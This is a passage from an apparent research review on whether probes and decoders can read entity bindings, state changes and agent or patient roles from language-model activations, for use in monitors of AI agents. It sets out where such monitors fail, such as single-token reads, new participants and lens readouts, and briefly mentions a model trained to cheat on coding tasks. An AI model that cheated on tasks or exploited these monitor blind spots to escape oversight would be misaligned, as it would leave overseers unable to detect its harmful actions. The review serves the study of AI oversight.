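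A model could use both codes, with added marks at each participant's own token and products at the full stop, where Zhang and McCoy, and McCoy and colleagues, found role-filler structure. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out that if a model chose new shared IDs for every text, a linear probe might find no useful signal, because only the match between two words would be informative. The IDs in these experiments were consistent enough across texts for averaging to work, but knowing that a file has ID 1 doesn't help a monitor much unless it also knows who else has ID 1. To find out, it has to compare activations at two tokens, which requires a bilinear decoder even if the model simply adds the IDs to the activations.

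A useful experiment would train a linear probe and a bilinear decoder on one set of participants and test them on very different ones, first at each participant's token and then at the end of the sentence. If the linear probe transferred at the participants' tokens, the model would have an added role mark there that a monitor could read with little compute. If only the bilinear decoder transferred, the monitor would need to supply a vector for each participant it checked.

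## How many entities and changes can language models keep track of?

Open language models with up to 12 billion parameters can match about 3 to 24 names to their values before their recall falls halfway to chance level. By the same lenient standard, a single activation vector in a 12-billion-parameter model could in theory hold more than a thousand pairs. This gap suggests that models lose track mainly because they retrieve the wrong pair or fail to work out a change, and less because an activation vector runs out of room.

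### Recalling pairs from a list

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested models by giving them a list of entities, each paired with a one-word task, and then asking for one entity's task. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the right task above the other 24 possible tasks, so guessing would score 0.04. In some tests, unrelated text separated the list from the question.

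The paper defines capacity as the list length at which recall falls halfway from the model's score on a single pair to guessing. For a model that always recalls a single pair, the halfway point is a recall of 0.52. For 30 models, the paper reports k*, the shortest tested list length at which recall was below the halfway point. For 12 smaller models, it also fits a smooth curve to recall at many list lengths and uses it to estimate K50, the length at which recall reaches the halfway point.

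| Family | Parameters (billions) | k* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, at least 24, 16 |
| OPT | 1.3, 6.7 | 10, at least 24 |
| OLMo-2 | 7, at four stages of training | 16 at every stage |

The median k* was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones, though the test could not measure a k* above 24. A transformer with 5 million parameters, trained only on this task, tracked about 3.7 pairs, though by a different measure.

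K50 grew roughly as N^0.82, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large could handle about 6.6 times as many pairs. The fit used 11 models with at most 3 billion parameters, and k* barely changed across the Pythia family, so the fit is a weak guide to larger models. The two measures also give different results for some models. OPT-1.3B, for example, has a k* of 10 but a K50 of 38.

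By either measure, a model at capacity gets about half its answers wrong, which would be useless for monitoring. On the steepest curve Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted, a model keeps 90% of its single-pair performance only up to about 30% of K50, and on the shallower curves that limit is lower. An event also involves several bindings. If a model recalls the agent, the action and the patient with 90% probability each, it recalls all three correctly between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on how often the errors occur together.

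### Is crosstalk the cause?

Pythia-12B's activation vectors have 5,120 numbers, as in the earlier calculations. With 25 possible fillers and the same halfway standard, the crosstalk formula gives a limit of about 1,280 bindings per vector, but Pythia-12B's k* is 4. Crosstalk alone would produce a limit of 4 only if the bindings shared about 16 dimensions.

The length of the activation vector doesn't explain the differences between models either. The vector is five times as long in the largest Pythia model in the table as in the smallest, while k* goes from 3 to 4. Qwen2.5-3B has activations of only 2,048 numbers, yet it recalls at least six times as many pairs as Pythia-12B.

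The formula describes a single vector, though, and a model that leaves each pair at its own tokens should have even less crosstalk. The difficult part is then finding the right token. Attention may do this by comparing binding marks that occupy only a few directions, as in the grid that Dai and colleagues decoded from two to five directions. Those directions could be crowded even though the activation as a whole has plenty of room, which would cause a kind of crosstalk when the model searches for a binding rather than when it stores one.

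The pattern of errors supports this reading. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to predict which answers would be wrong in seven models. An entity's place in the list predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.84, and adding the overlap between the entities' vectors raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. When a model answered with the wrong task, that task belonged to the entity with the most similar vector in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. So similarity between the entities' vectors didn't cause the confusion. But the vectors came from the entities' own tokens, which precede the tasks, so the test can't rule out crosstalk among complete entity-task pairs at a later token.

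The models Ravulapalli and Chadha tested did best on pairs near the start of the list, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the strongest positional signal at both ends. Ravulapalli and Chadha put unrelated text between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last pairs.

Adding 256 tokens of that unrelated text lowered recall of a single pair by 0.14 in the median model and by 0.54 in Pythia-410M. Other pairs can't have caused this drop, because the list had only one, but the text itself can add noise or draw attention away. With eight pairs, median recall across eight models fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Most transcripts are far longer than 256 tokens.

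Recall scores can't settle whether a model loses a binding or merely fails to find it. Suppose that a value survives with probability s, that the model finds a surviving value with probability a, and that it otherwise guesses, with a chance b of being right. Its recall is then

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

The scores depend only on the product of s and a, so poor access alone can produce exactly the same scores as poor storage alone. Telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

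In seven of eight models, an entity's place in the list accounted for more than 98% of the variance in the activations at the entities' tokens. A bilinear decoder that used these activations as its participant vectors would therefore mostly match entities by their place in the list. To avoid this, its designers would first have to subtract the average activation for each place from each activation at that place.

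### Two participants on one token

A relation connects two participants, so at some token the model may need to represent both at once. *Slot Machines* examined how Qwen3-32B does this. The prompts described eight characters in four sentences each, and every description implied one of 15 traits, such as honesty or patience. At each full stop, a probe predicted the trait of every character described so far. The probe had several sets of weights, called slots, and learned which one to use for each character.

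With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, averaged over all characters and full stops. Its accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing. One slot held the trait of the character being described, and another held the trait of the character before. The probe read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's well, but its accuracy dropped sharply for earlier characters, except the first.

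The two slots use nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. A probe trained to detect honesty in the current character would therefore be of little use for detecting it in the previous one. This is another reason to vary the order of the participants in a role probe's training data.

To find out what the model uses the second slot for, the researchers altered it and observed whether the answers changed:

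| Question | Does altering the prior-entity slot affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

The model used the second slot to relate one character to the next, but it retrieved facts about a single character from that character's own tokens. Deception involves two participants, so a monitor might benefit from reading both slots. But the slots follow the order in which the characters are described, and no character acted on another in these tests. Like binding IDs, the slots may therefore not show which character is deceiving the other.

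The open models had trouble with two relations on one token in pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, and much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 often failed too. Even 75% would not show that a model stores both relations, because it can reach that score by storing one relation per token and guessing the other. Most models were almost perfect when each relation had its own sentence, so the vocabulary did not cause the errors.

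Among the frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. The researchers could not inspect these models' internals, but they suggest that the models may use a neighbouring token or store a combined vector for each subject and verb, such as "Alice prepares", which would resemble a role-filler product. A simpler method is for a model to restate the sentence as two separate ones in its written reasoning, so that each relation has its own token. A monitor could then read the relations from the restatement.

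In another test, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and the same two slots appeared. The result was the same when each described itself. The model is the most important participant to monitor, but it may therefore have no special mark distinguishing it from other characters. However, the self-descriptions were part of a game, so the model may represent itself differently when it acts as an AI agent.

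### Does the last token hold the current state?

Events in a transcript also change things. Files move, users lose permissions, and plans get dropped. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in every box, then describes up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. It ends with a question in the form of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained three kinds of linear probe on the activation at that final "the", with these results for CodeLlama-13B:

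| Probe | What it predicts about an object | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Which box it is in, if any | Below 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Local | Whether it is in the box in question | Nearly 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mention | Whether the text mentioned it | High | 0.5 |

The final activation held a list of the objects in the text and fairly accurate information about Box 1's contents, but no consistent record of the other boxes. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. CodeLlama-13B's activations had room for more, since they also have 5,120 numbers and seven boxes with at most three objects each need no more than 21 bindings. The model apparently didn't gather information that it didn't need to predict the next word.

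The researchers also tested whether the model updates the contents of a box step by step. If it did, the earlier states should be readable in earlier layers, but they were not. They concluded that the model collects all the relevant operations in parallel once it knows which box the question is about.

Accuracy overstates how well even the local probe works, because most objects aren't in the box in question. The probe found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects it reported were actually there. A similar probe, applied at the box number inside each operation, had an accuracy of 88% but found only 29% of the objects present, and only 13% of those it reported were actually there.

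One reason for caution is that the models often got the contents wrong themselves. In the prompt format used for these probes, Llama-3.1-70B gave a box's full contents correctly in at most 56% of cases, however many times the box had changed. With two worked examples in the prompt, it scored 91% after one change and 57% after seven. A model that does the task well might keep a fuller record of the contents in its activations.

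Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had earlier reported a more hopeful result in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They trained linear probes on BART and T5 to read the current state of beakers in a chemistry task and of objects in a text game. The best probes got everything right for 75.5% of the beakers and 96.9% of the game's objects, compared with 62.7% for assuming that no beaker ever changed and 81.8% for always predicting an object's most common state. However, they recovered the whole situation in only 14.3% of the chemistry texts and 53.8% of the game texts. The models also used these representations. When the researchers swapped in the encoding of an emptied beaker, the models usually went on to generate instructions consistent with that beaker being empty.

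The difference in how the models process text helps reconcile the two results. BART and T5 encode the whole input at once, so the activation where a beaker first appears can reflect a later sentence that empties it. In a model that processes text from left to right, that activation can reflect only the text up to that point.

### Removing a binding

Tang and colleagues found that when an object is removed from a box, a mark at the object's token makes the model less likely to name that object in any box. A probe could read which box the removal applied to from the activation at the box number, but erasing this information did not change the model's answer. Erasing the mark brought the object back into the answer, so the model relied on the mark even though its activations also specified the box.

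In the original texts every object was unique, so removing it everywhere gave the right answer. The researchers predicted that the mark would cause errors in three new situations, and measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
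| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The second situation matters for judging harm, since deleting a file is much less serious if another copy exists. A model with this weakness might represent both copies as gone after one is deleted, and a monitor that decoded this state would wrongly report that the file was lost. If the model instead assumes a second copy remains when the file really is lost, the monitor would miss the loss. The larger model made fewer mistakes in all three situations, so the weakness may be fading, but the mechanism shows how a model can usually be right without tracking where things are.

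### Old values and long chains of changes

When a text updates a variable several times, models tend to answer with an old value. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this "stale binding". Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on long texts without repeated updates, but it made 333 errors when the texts included them, and 331 of those answers were old values of the right variable. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When there are few updates, the wrong answers are mostly values from just before the latest one, and as updates accumulate they come from much further back.

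This looks like a retrieval error, because a probe could still read the current value in most of these cases. The share of attention going to old values was also 19 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in right ones. Guo and colleagues then replaced activations in failed runs with those from successful runs. Doing this in late layers closed 78% of the gap between the scores of the old and current values, while doing it in earlier layers had no benefit.

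They explain the errors with a simple model in which the chance of copying a value equals the share of attention it receives. If the current value gets 30% of the attention and ten old values get 7% each, the language model answers with an old value 70% of the time. The same could happen to an AI agent that has revised its plan ten times.

Some failures involve more than choosing the wrong version. Guo and colleagues gave models logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, where the effect of each operation depended on the ones before. No line of the logs gave the final state, so the models had to compute it. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine of its responses cut off at the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. Their errors on the logs look more like missed updates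 than a wrong choice of version.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates changes by difficulty:

| Type of change | Example in code | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A value set once | let x = 4 | Good |
| A value overwritten | x = 2 | Good |
| A value computed from its old value | x = x + 3 | Worse as the sequence gets longer |
| A value taken from another variable, as in a swap | (x, y) = (y, x) | Worse as the sequence gets longer, near zero on the hardest problems |

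The result in the last row has a theoretical explanation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work in a single pass. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, it can't follow arbitrary swaps in arbitrarily long texts without writing out intermediate steps. Written reasoning supplies such steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 made their errors even after reasoning.

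Most changes in transcripts are probably of the easier types, such as a file getting a new owner. AI agents can also check the current state instead of tracking a long chain of changes, for example by running a command that lists a folder's contents. The models in Guo and colleagues' test made no errors when reading the current state.

### What a monitor misses if it reads one token

A monitor that reads only the activation at the last token of a long transcript gets the information the model has gathered to predict the next token. If the AI agent is about to write a status message, that activation may not encode who deleted the backup 10,000 tokens earlier, even if the model could answer correctly when asked. If a probe finds no harmful event in that activation, this is little evidence that none occurred.

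The best single token to read is probably the one just before a tool call. The model has to produce the name of the file or recipient next, much as it has to name the object in the box, so the activations there should encode that binding. They are less likely to encode the agent role, because a command such as "delete backup" doesn't include who runs it. The monitor can get that from the transcript's format, since the AI agent issues its own tool calls.

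A monitor could read events elsewhere in the transcript where the text describes them, using the activation at the last participant mentioned in each event. This avoids the model's retrieval errors, and linear probes take little enough compute to run at many tokens. But such an activation can't reflect what happens later, including a change of plan. The model also may not use the information later, even if the monitor reads it correctly there. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues found that repairing the attention key at the latest update corrected 93% of the failures when the question immediately followed the update, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

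Another option is to append a question such as "Who deleted the backup?" to a copy of the transcript and read the activation at the end. The success of the local probes suggests that this would make the model gather the relevant bindings. But the monitor would need the right question and would be exposed to the model's retrieval errors. A program outside the model could instead keep a ledger of the decoded events, update it with ordinary code, and correct it whenever a tool returns the current state. The program would handle swaps and overwrites exactly, but the ledger's accuracy would still depend on how well the probes read each event. At 99% accuracy per event, a transcript with 1,000 events would leave about ten errors in the ledger, and any of them could affect later entries.

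## Can a probe tell who acts from who is acted on?

A probe can tell who acts from who is acted on if its training data included the same participants. In three recent models, a linear probe identified whether a participant was the agent or the patient with about 98% accuracy. With new participants, its accuracy was only slightly above chance at one token and well below chance at another, partly because of how the test was designed. An earlier study of older models found much less role information, but its classifiers had a harder task.

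### Older models group sentences by grammar

Denning and colleagues started from 94 active sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". For each, they made a version with the participants swapped, "The author saved the lawyer", and a passive version with the same meaning as the original, "The author was saved by the lawyer". They compared the vectors that BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon produced for the whole sentence. In all four models, the original was more similar to the swapped sentence than to the passive one. The 117 people who rated such pairs judged the passive sentence more similar to the original.

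A probe needs only one direction that carries the role, even if that direction has little effect on the overall similarity between vectors. The second experiment therefore trained linear classifiers. It used 50 sets of sentences about giving, each with 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". Every construction also appeared with the man and the woman swapped. The researchers subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and trained a classifier to decide from the difference whether the roles in the two sentences matched. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of held-out constructions.

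Accuracy mostly stayed below 0.6. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged about 0.63, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions the researchers held out. In nearly 35% of the combinations it did no better than guessing.

A classifier did better when it received only the weights between the main words from one of BERT's attention heads, reaching 0.79. Choosing the best of the 144 heads inflates this score slightly, but the accuracy hardly changed with how much the two sentences differed in grammar. In most constructions, the verbs in this head attended more to the giver than to the recipient. BERT therefore identifies the giver, even though its sentence vector barely reflects this.

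Other tests also found that models from that period responded weakly to roles. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) measured how unexpected the verb was to models in "which customer the waitress served" and in "which waitress the customer served". The smallest GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to the swap, and BERT, RoBERTa and the larger GPT-2 models reacted less to it than when a participant was replaced with a different noun. All of them reacted strongly when the verb's form also changed, as in a meal that "was devouring" instead of "was devoured". Lee and colleagues suspect that the models relied on such cues in the words themselves.

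### Could a linear classifier have detected the reversal?

Subtracting two sentence vectors can make a reversal of roles impossible for a linear classifier to detect reliably. Call the two held-out constructions A and B, and write 1 when the man gives and 2 when the woman gives. If the researchers always subtract construction B from construction A, then

(A1 − B1) + (A2 − B2) = (A1 − B2) + (A2 − B1)

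The roles match in both pairs on the left and are reversed in both pairs on the right. A linear classifier's scores for the left pairs must have the same total as its scores for the right pairs, so it can get at most three of the four pairs right. Its accuracy can't exceed 0.75, however clearly the model encodes the roles. Joining the two vectors end to end, which Denning and colleagues also tried, doesn't remove this limit.

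A different order lets the classifier learn what a reversal looks like. If the sentence in which the man gives always comes first in a reversed pair, the differences on the right become A1 − B2 and B1 − A2, and the equation no longer holds. The paper doesn't state the order, but the accuracy of 0.995 is above the limit of 0.75, so at least some pairs must have been in a helpful order.

The limit therefore can't explain all the low scores. More likely, the classifier often learned a pattern that worked for the ten constructions it was trained on but not for the other two. For example, a classifier that relied on which noun came first would do well on some combinations of constructions and badly on others.

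### Recent models and familiar participants

Dawlah and colleagues used three pairs of participants: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. For each pair, they wrote groups of four sentences that varied whether one participant (the target) came first or second and whether it was the agent or the patient. They used active and passive sentences, clefts such as "It was the doctor who…", relative clauses, and sentences about giving, for a total of 2,400 sentences for each model.

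The probe read one activation at the end of the sentence, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. Its accuracy was 0.989 on Qwen3.6-27B, 0.975 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.978 on Gemma-3-27B-IT, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

This result separates agents from subjects, which the earlier fits to active sentences could not do. A linear probe could not have done this well on active and passive sentences from a plain sum of word order and the verb's voice, so the activation must encode the combination of the two. On Qwen3.6-27B, the probe was also more reliable than asking the model who did what, which gave the right participant in only 79% of cases.

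But a probe can reach 0.98 without a general code for roles, by learning each participant's roles separately. The paper also doesn't explain how training sentences were separated from test sentences within a pair, so the two sets may have been very similar.

### What happens with new participants?

To test transfer to new entities, Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third. When the probe read the activation at the target's token, its accuracy was 0.594 on Qwen3.6-27B, 0.644 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.601 on Gemma-3-27B-IT. Its accuracy fell to 0.283 on all three models when it read the activation at the end of the sentence, which is far worse than guessing.

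The scores at the target's token look better once we account for the fact that the model hasn't always read enough of the sentence to identify the target. The model has read only "The doctor" when it reaches "doctor" in both "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse", so the activation there is the same and the probe gets exactly one of them right. Half the sentences mention the target first, so if the same limit applies to all four constructions, the best possible accuracy is 0.75, and the reported scores imply an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.79 on sentences that mention the target second.

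On Qwen3.6-27B, a probe restricted to 16 random directions came close to that ceiling. It scored 0.713, which implies about 0.93 when the target comes second. The probe on the full activation had 5,120 weights to fit and only 1,600 training sentences, so it may have memorised details of the two training pairs. On the Gemma models, however, the restricted probe did no better than the full one.

Even a score of 0.93 would not prove that the probe reads roles. When the target comes second, it is the agent in passive sentences ("was treated by the doctor") and the patient in active ones ("treated the doctor"), so a probe could pass if it only detected the word "by" just before the target. Testing this requires sentences in which the agent comes second without "by", such as "It was the nurse that the doctor treated", and a separate accuracy figure for them. Dawlah and colleagues report only the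 average over all constructions.

The test at the end of the sentence has a deeper problem. The activation there is the same whichever participant the researchers ask about, and the probe isn't given the target's name. It could score 0.98 on familiar pairs only because the target was predictable, presumably because it was always the same member of the pair. With a new pair, the probe's input doesn't indicate whether the correct answer is the driver's role or the passenger's. If the researchers had asked about the other member of each new pair, the same predictions would have scored 0.717 instead of 0.283.

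Dawlah and colleagues also attribute the low score to the probing setup, because they found it in every part of the activation they tested. The score is therefore poor evidence that models lack a general code for roles, but it does show that a probe trained on a few pairs can't be relied on to give a meaningful answer when a monitor applies it at the end of a sentence about someone else.

### Why the two studies disagree

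| | Denning and colleagues | Dawlah and colleagues, familiar pairs | Dawlah and colleagues, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2, Persimmon | Qwen3.6-27B, two Gemma-3 models | The same three |
| Input to the classifier | Difference between two sentences | One activation | One activation |
| Participants in the test | Familiar | Familiar | New |
| Constructions in the test | New | Probably familiar | Familiar |
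| Accuracy | Mostly below 0.6 | 0.975 to 0.989 | 0.594 to 0.644 at the target, 0.283 at the end |

Newer models probably explain part of the gap. A probe can't find much in a model whose activations barely change when two participants swap roles, such as the smallest GPT-2. But neither study tested the other's models, and within the older group, Llama 2 did no better than the much smaller GPT-2. Token position explains little of the main disagreement, because both high and low scores came from tokens at the end of the sentence.

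The two studies differ more in their tasks than in their positions. Denning and colleagues required the classifier to handle new constructions and compare two sentences, while the probe that reached 0.98 only had to classify one sentence, probably in a construction it was trained on. The roles also differed: in the sentences about giving, "patient" means the recipient, whereas three-quarters of the newer study's sentences contrast an agent with a true patient, which may be easier to decode than a recipient.

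Repeating the newer study with one construction left out of training would show how much of the gap comes from the models. Neither study left out a construction and a pair of participants at the same time. That test would be closer to real monitoring, because an AI agent's transcript regularly describes unfamiliar participants in unfamiliar wordings.

### Would a product code explain the poor transfer?

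A product code would predict much of this pattern, though this is an inference from the theory and not something the experiments tested. Suppose that the activation at a participant's token contains the product of its filler and role vectors. A probe trained on the doctor and the teacher would learn weights like

W = (f_doctor + f_teacher) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

Suppose all the vectors have length one, the two role vectors are at right angles, and the vectors for any two different occupations have a dot product of 0.2. The doctor then scores 1.2 as the agent and −1.2 as the patient, while the driver, who was not in the training data, scores 0.4 and −0.4. The driver's scores have the right sign but are only a third as large, so noise would cause many more errors.

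At the end of the sentence, the activation holds both participants' products. The probe now has to tell "the doctor treated the nurse" from its reverse, so it learns

W = (f_doctor − f_nurse + f_teacher − f_student) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient)

The score is 1.6 or −1.6 for the doctor and the nurse, but exactly 0 for the driver and the passenger, because whatever the occupations have in common cancels out. The product code therefore predicts near-perfect accuracy on familiar pairs, some transfer at the participant's token and no transfer at the end.

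It doesn't predict a score as low as 0.283. A score that low would require the difference between driver and passenger to point away from the differences between doctor and nurse and between teacher and student, which is possible, but I see no obvious reason for it. Three different models got the identical score, which suggests the cause is in the sentences or their labels.

Other codes also fit these results. A role mark added at each participant's token would also transfer there, and more strongly, which would be consistent with the score of 0.713 on Qwen3.6-27B. At the end of the sentence, the model could then use either products or an unrelated vector for each filler and role. The poor transfer is therefore compatible with a product code but gives little reason to prefer it over the alternatives.

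A bilinear decoder would be more informative, since it would take as input the participant whose role it has to report. Dawlah and colleagues tried a quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of numbers within the activation, because they expected a tensor product to require one. But this probe still didn't receive the participant, and they report its scores only for small parts of the activation. At the target's token, it scored 0.522 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B using only the part called the "verbalizable workspace".

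### The verbalizable workspace

The workspace is a part of the activation that researchers can translate into words without training a probe. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool for reading it called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, now and at later tokens, and averages this over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

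scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The model uses the matrix W_U to turn its last activation into predictions, and norm rescales the vector. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point, even if it never produces them in this text. Each token has its own direction in the activation, and the workspace is the set of all sums of a few of these directions with positive weights.

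The lens appeals for monitoring because its words can reveal something absent from the output. When Gurnee and colleagues gave an ordinary coding request to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the response. But they warn that the lens represents the workspace as a loose collection of concepts. A reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three belong together. Likewise, a reading with "model", "user" and "deceive" doesn't show who is deceiving whom.

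Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the roles were nevertheless present there. They separated each activation into its workspace part, made from the 16 most active lens directions, and everything else. The ranges cover the three models:

| The probe reads | Familiar pairs, end of sentence | New pairs, target's token |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.975 to 0.989 | 0.594 to 0.644 |
| Everything outside the workspace | 0.949 to 0.984 | 0.603 to 0.626 |
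| 16 random directions | 0.589 to 0.643 | 0.575 to 0.713 |
| The workspace | 0.573 to 0.587 | 0.510 to 0.524 |

The fall from 0.98 to 0.58 overstates the difference, because any slice that small loses most of the role information. The random directions are a fairer comparison, and the workspace did worse than them on every model, even with other settings and more flexible probes. Removing the workspace hardly reduced the probe's accuracy on familiar pairs. A monitor that reads lens words would therefore miss roles that a probe on the full activation could find.

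**Steering** tests whether changing an activation changes the roles the model assigns. The researchers estimated a role direction for each participant, pushed the activation along it, and asked the model who had acted. On Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards the agent role raised the log-odds of naming that participant by 0.94, and pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99. A push of the same size in a random direction changed them by 0.01. The answers also moved in both directions on Gemma-3-27B-IT, but not on Qwen3.6-27B.

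A push can make a model more likely to say "doctor" without changing who it represents as the agent. The researchers therefore calculated a binding score, which measures how much a push narrows the gap between the model's answers to a sentence with the doctor as agent and one with the doctor as patient. On all three models, the role push had no more effect on this score than a push along the direction of someone who wasn't in the sentence. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, for example, the strongest role push gave −0.18 and the absent participant's direction gave −0.22. A push that changed who the model represents as the agent should have given a positive score.

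This null result is weak for two reasons. First, the edits may have been too weak. The researchers tested their editing method by swapping the lens components for two participants, which should have changed the model's answer, but the probability of the other participant rose by at most 0.0048, below the 0.05 they had required. Second, the binding score could miss a real role code. If a push raises the log-odds by the same amount in both versions of the sentence, as an added role mark well might, the gap between the versions doesn't change and the score is zero.

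In an ablation experiment, the researchers deleted the ten most active lens directions and compared the effect on questions about roles with the effect on questions about which participant fitted a profession. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, deleting them at the target's token reduced accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on professions stayed at 0.920. The result held for three versions of the lens, and deleting ten random directions had almost no effect. Deleting the workspace at the end of the sentence did not cause a similar drop.

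The deletion had no clear effect at either token on Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma-3-12B lost accuracy on roles at the target's token, but also on professions, so the damage may not have been specific to roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than Gemma-3-12B and was also trained to follow instructions. Either difference could explain why its workspace mattered. Finding out which one did would be worthwhile because most AI agents run on models trained to follow instructions.

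The ablation result is consistent with the probe's poor score, because a model may need the word "doctor" in its workspace to answer a question about the doctor's role even if the role itself is stored elsewhere.

### Do single neurons carry the agent role?

If a few neurons marked the agent in every sentence, a monitor could watch them directly. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for such neurons in four small models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained the models only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. In each test, the model received a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and a linear readout had to mark the words that answered the question.

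With the trained layers frozen, the readout scored 36 to 45 on F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. With random layers it scored 24 to 26, so learning to predict words added 12 to 19 points of usable role information. The researchers let the token embeddings adapt in both cases, so the frozen score doesn't only measure what the model already knew. Probes on untouched activations scored only 10 to 26. The sentences were also natural ones, in which a model can often guess the agent by knowing, for example, that people take walks.

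They then disabled the neurons most selective for each role before training the models on the task. Disabling "agent neurons" lowered the F1 score for agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smallest models, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two largest. "Time neurons" were useful at every size, while disabling "location neurons" had no measurable effect.

The exact figures deserve little weight because each comes from one training run, and the scores were so low that a loss of 2.9 points reduced the smallest model's score to zero. But the effect also weakened with size in GPT-2 and Pythia models, over five runs each. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models spread the agent role over more of the network. A neuron that responds to agents in a small model is therefore a poor guide to what a large model uses, and a monitor is more likely to work if it reads a direction across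 many neurons.

### Recipients, beneficiaries and victims

Almost all the evidence concerns agents and patients:

| Role | Evidence for decoding it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or patient | About 0.98 with familiar participants | New participants and new constructions together |
| Recipient | Mostly below 0.6 against the giver, in older models | No separate result for a recent model |
| Beneficiary | Indirect, from predicting the next word | No test of which participant benefits |
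| Victim | None in these studies | No labels for harm |

Recipients matter because many tool calls send something, such as a file or a password, to someone. A quarter of the sentences in Dawlah and colleagues' study have a giver and a recipient, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for them separately. Even a high accuracy on those sentences would only show that the probe can tell the recipient from the giver. None of these studies tested whether a probe can tell a recipient from a patient. A probe would have to do this for "The model reported the user to the auditor", where the user is the patient and the auditor is the recipient.

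The work on beneficiaries, *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), instead traces which parts of a network cause its prediction to change when a sentence calls for a different role. For example, "The courier delivered the package to the" should continue with a place like "office", while changing "to the" to "with the" should produce an instrument like "truck". The paper covers eight roles, in three Pythia models and a Llama model with at most about a billion parameters.

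For each of the four roles the researchers report in detail, the 20 most important components in Pythia-1B accounted for about 90% of the measured effect. These components were largely different for each role. The components for instruments, locations and times each became indispensable early in training, by the researchers' criterion. Those for beneficiaries rose and fell in usefulness but never met that criterion.

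This is weak evidence that a model represents beneficiaries as participants in an event. A model can learn that a word for a person tends to follow a particular preposition without representing whom the event benefits. In a transcript, the beneficiary is often not next to such a preposition, or not named at all. When an AI agent raises a spending limit, the person who benefits may appear only in an earlier message.

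None of these studies trained a probe to find victims. A probe for patients would be a poor substitute, because a patient may benefit from the act, like the author whom the lawyer saved. A test of a victim probe would need harmful and helpful acts with the same participants in the same roles, so that the probe couldn't identify victims by role alone. It would also need cases like the deleted backup, where the victim takes no part in the event.

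## Can whole statements be decoded, even when the model's answer is wrong?

Researchers can decode whole statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" from a model's activations, and the decoded statements are often correct even when the model's answers are wrong. The evidence comes from short texts that pair people with countries, foods and jobs, or entities with tasks. Nobody in these texts acts on anybody else, so the method can't yet produce a statement like "the model deceives the user".

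### Building a statement from its parts

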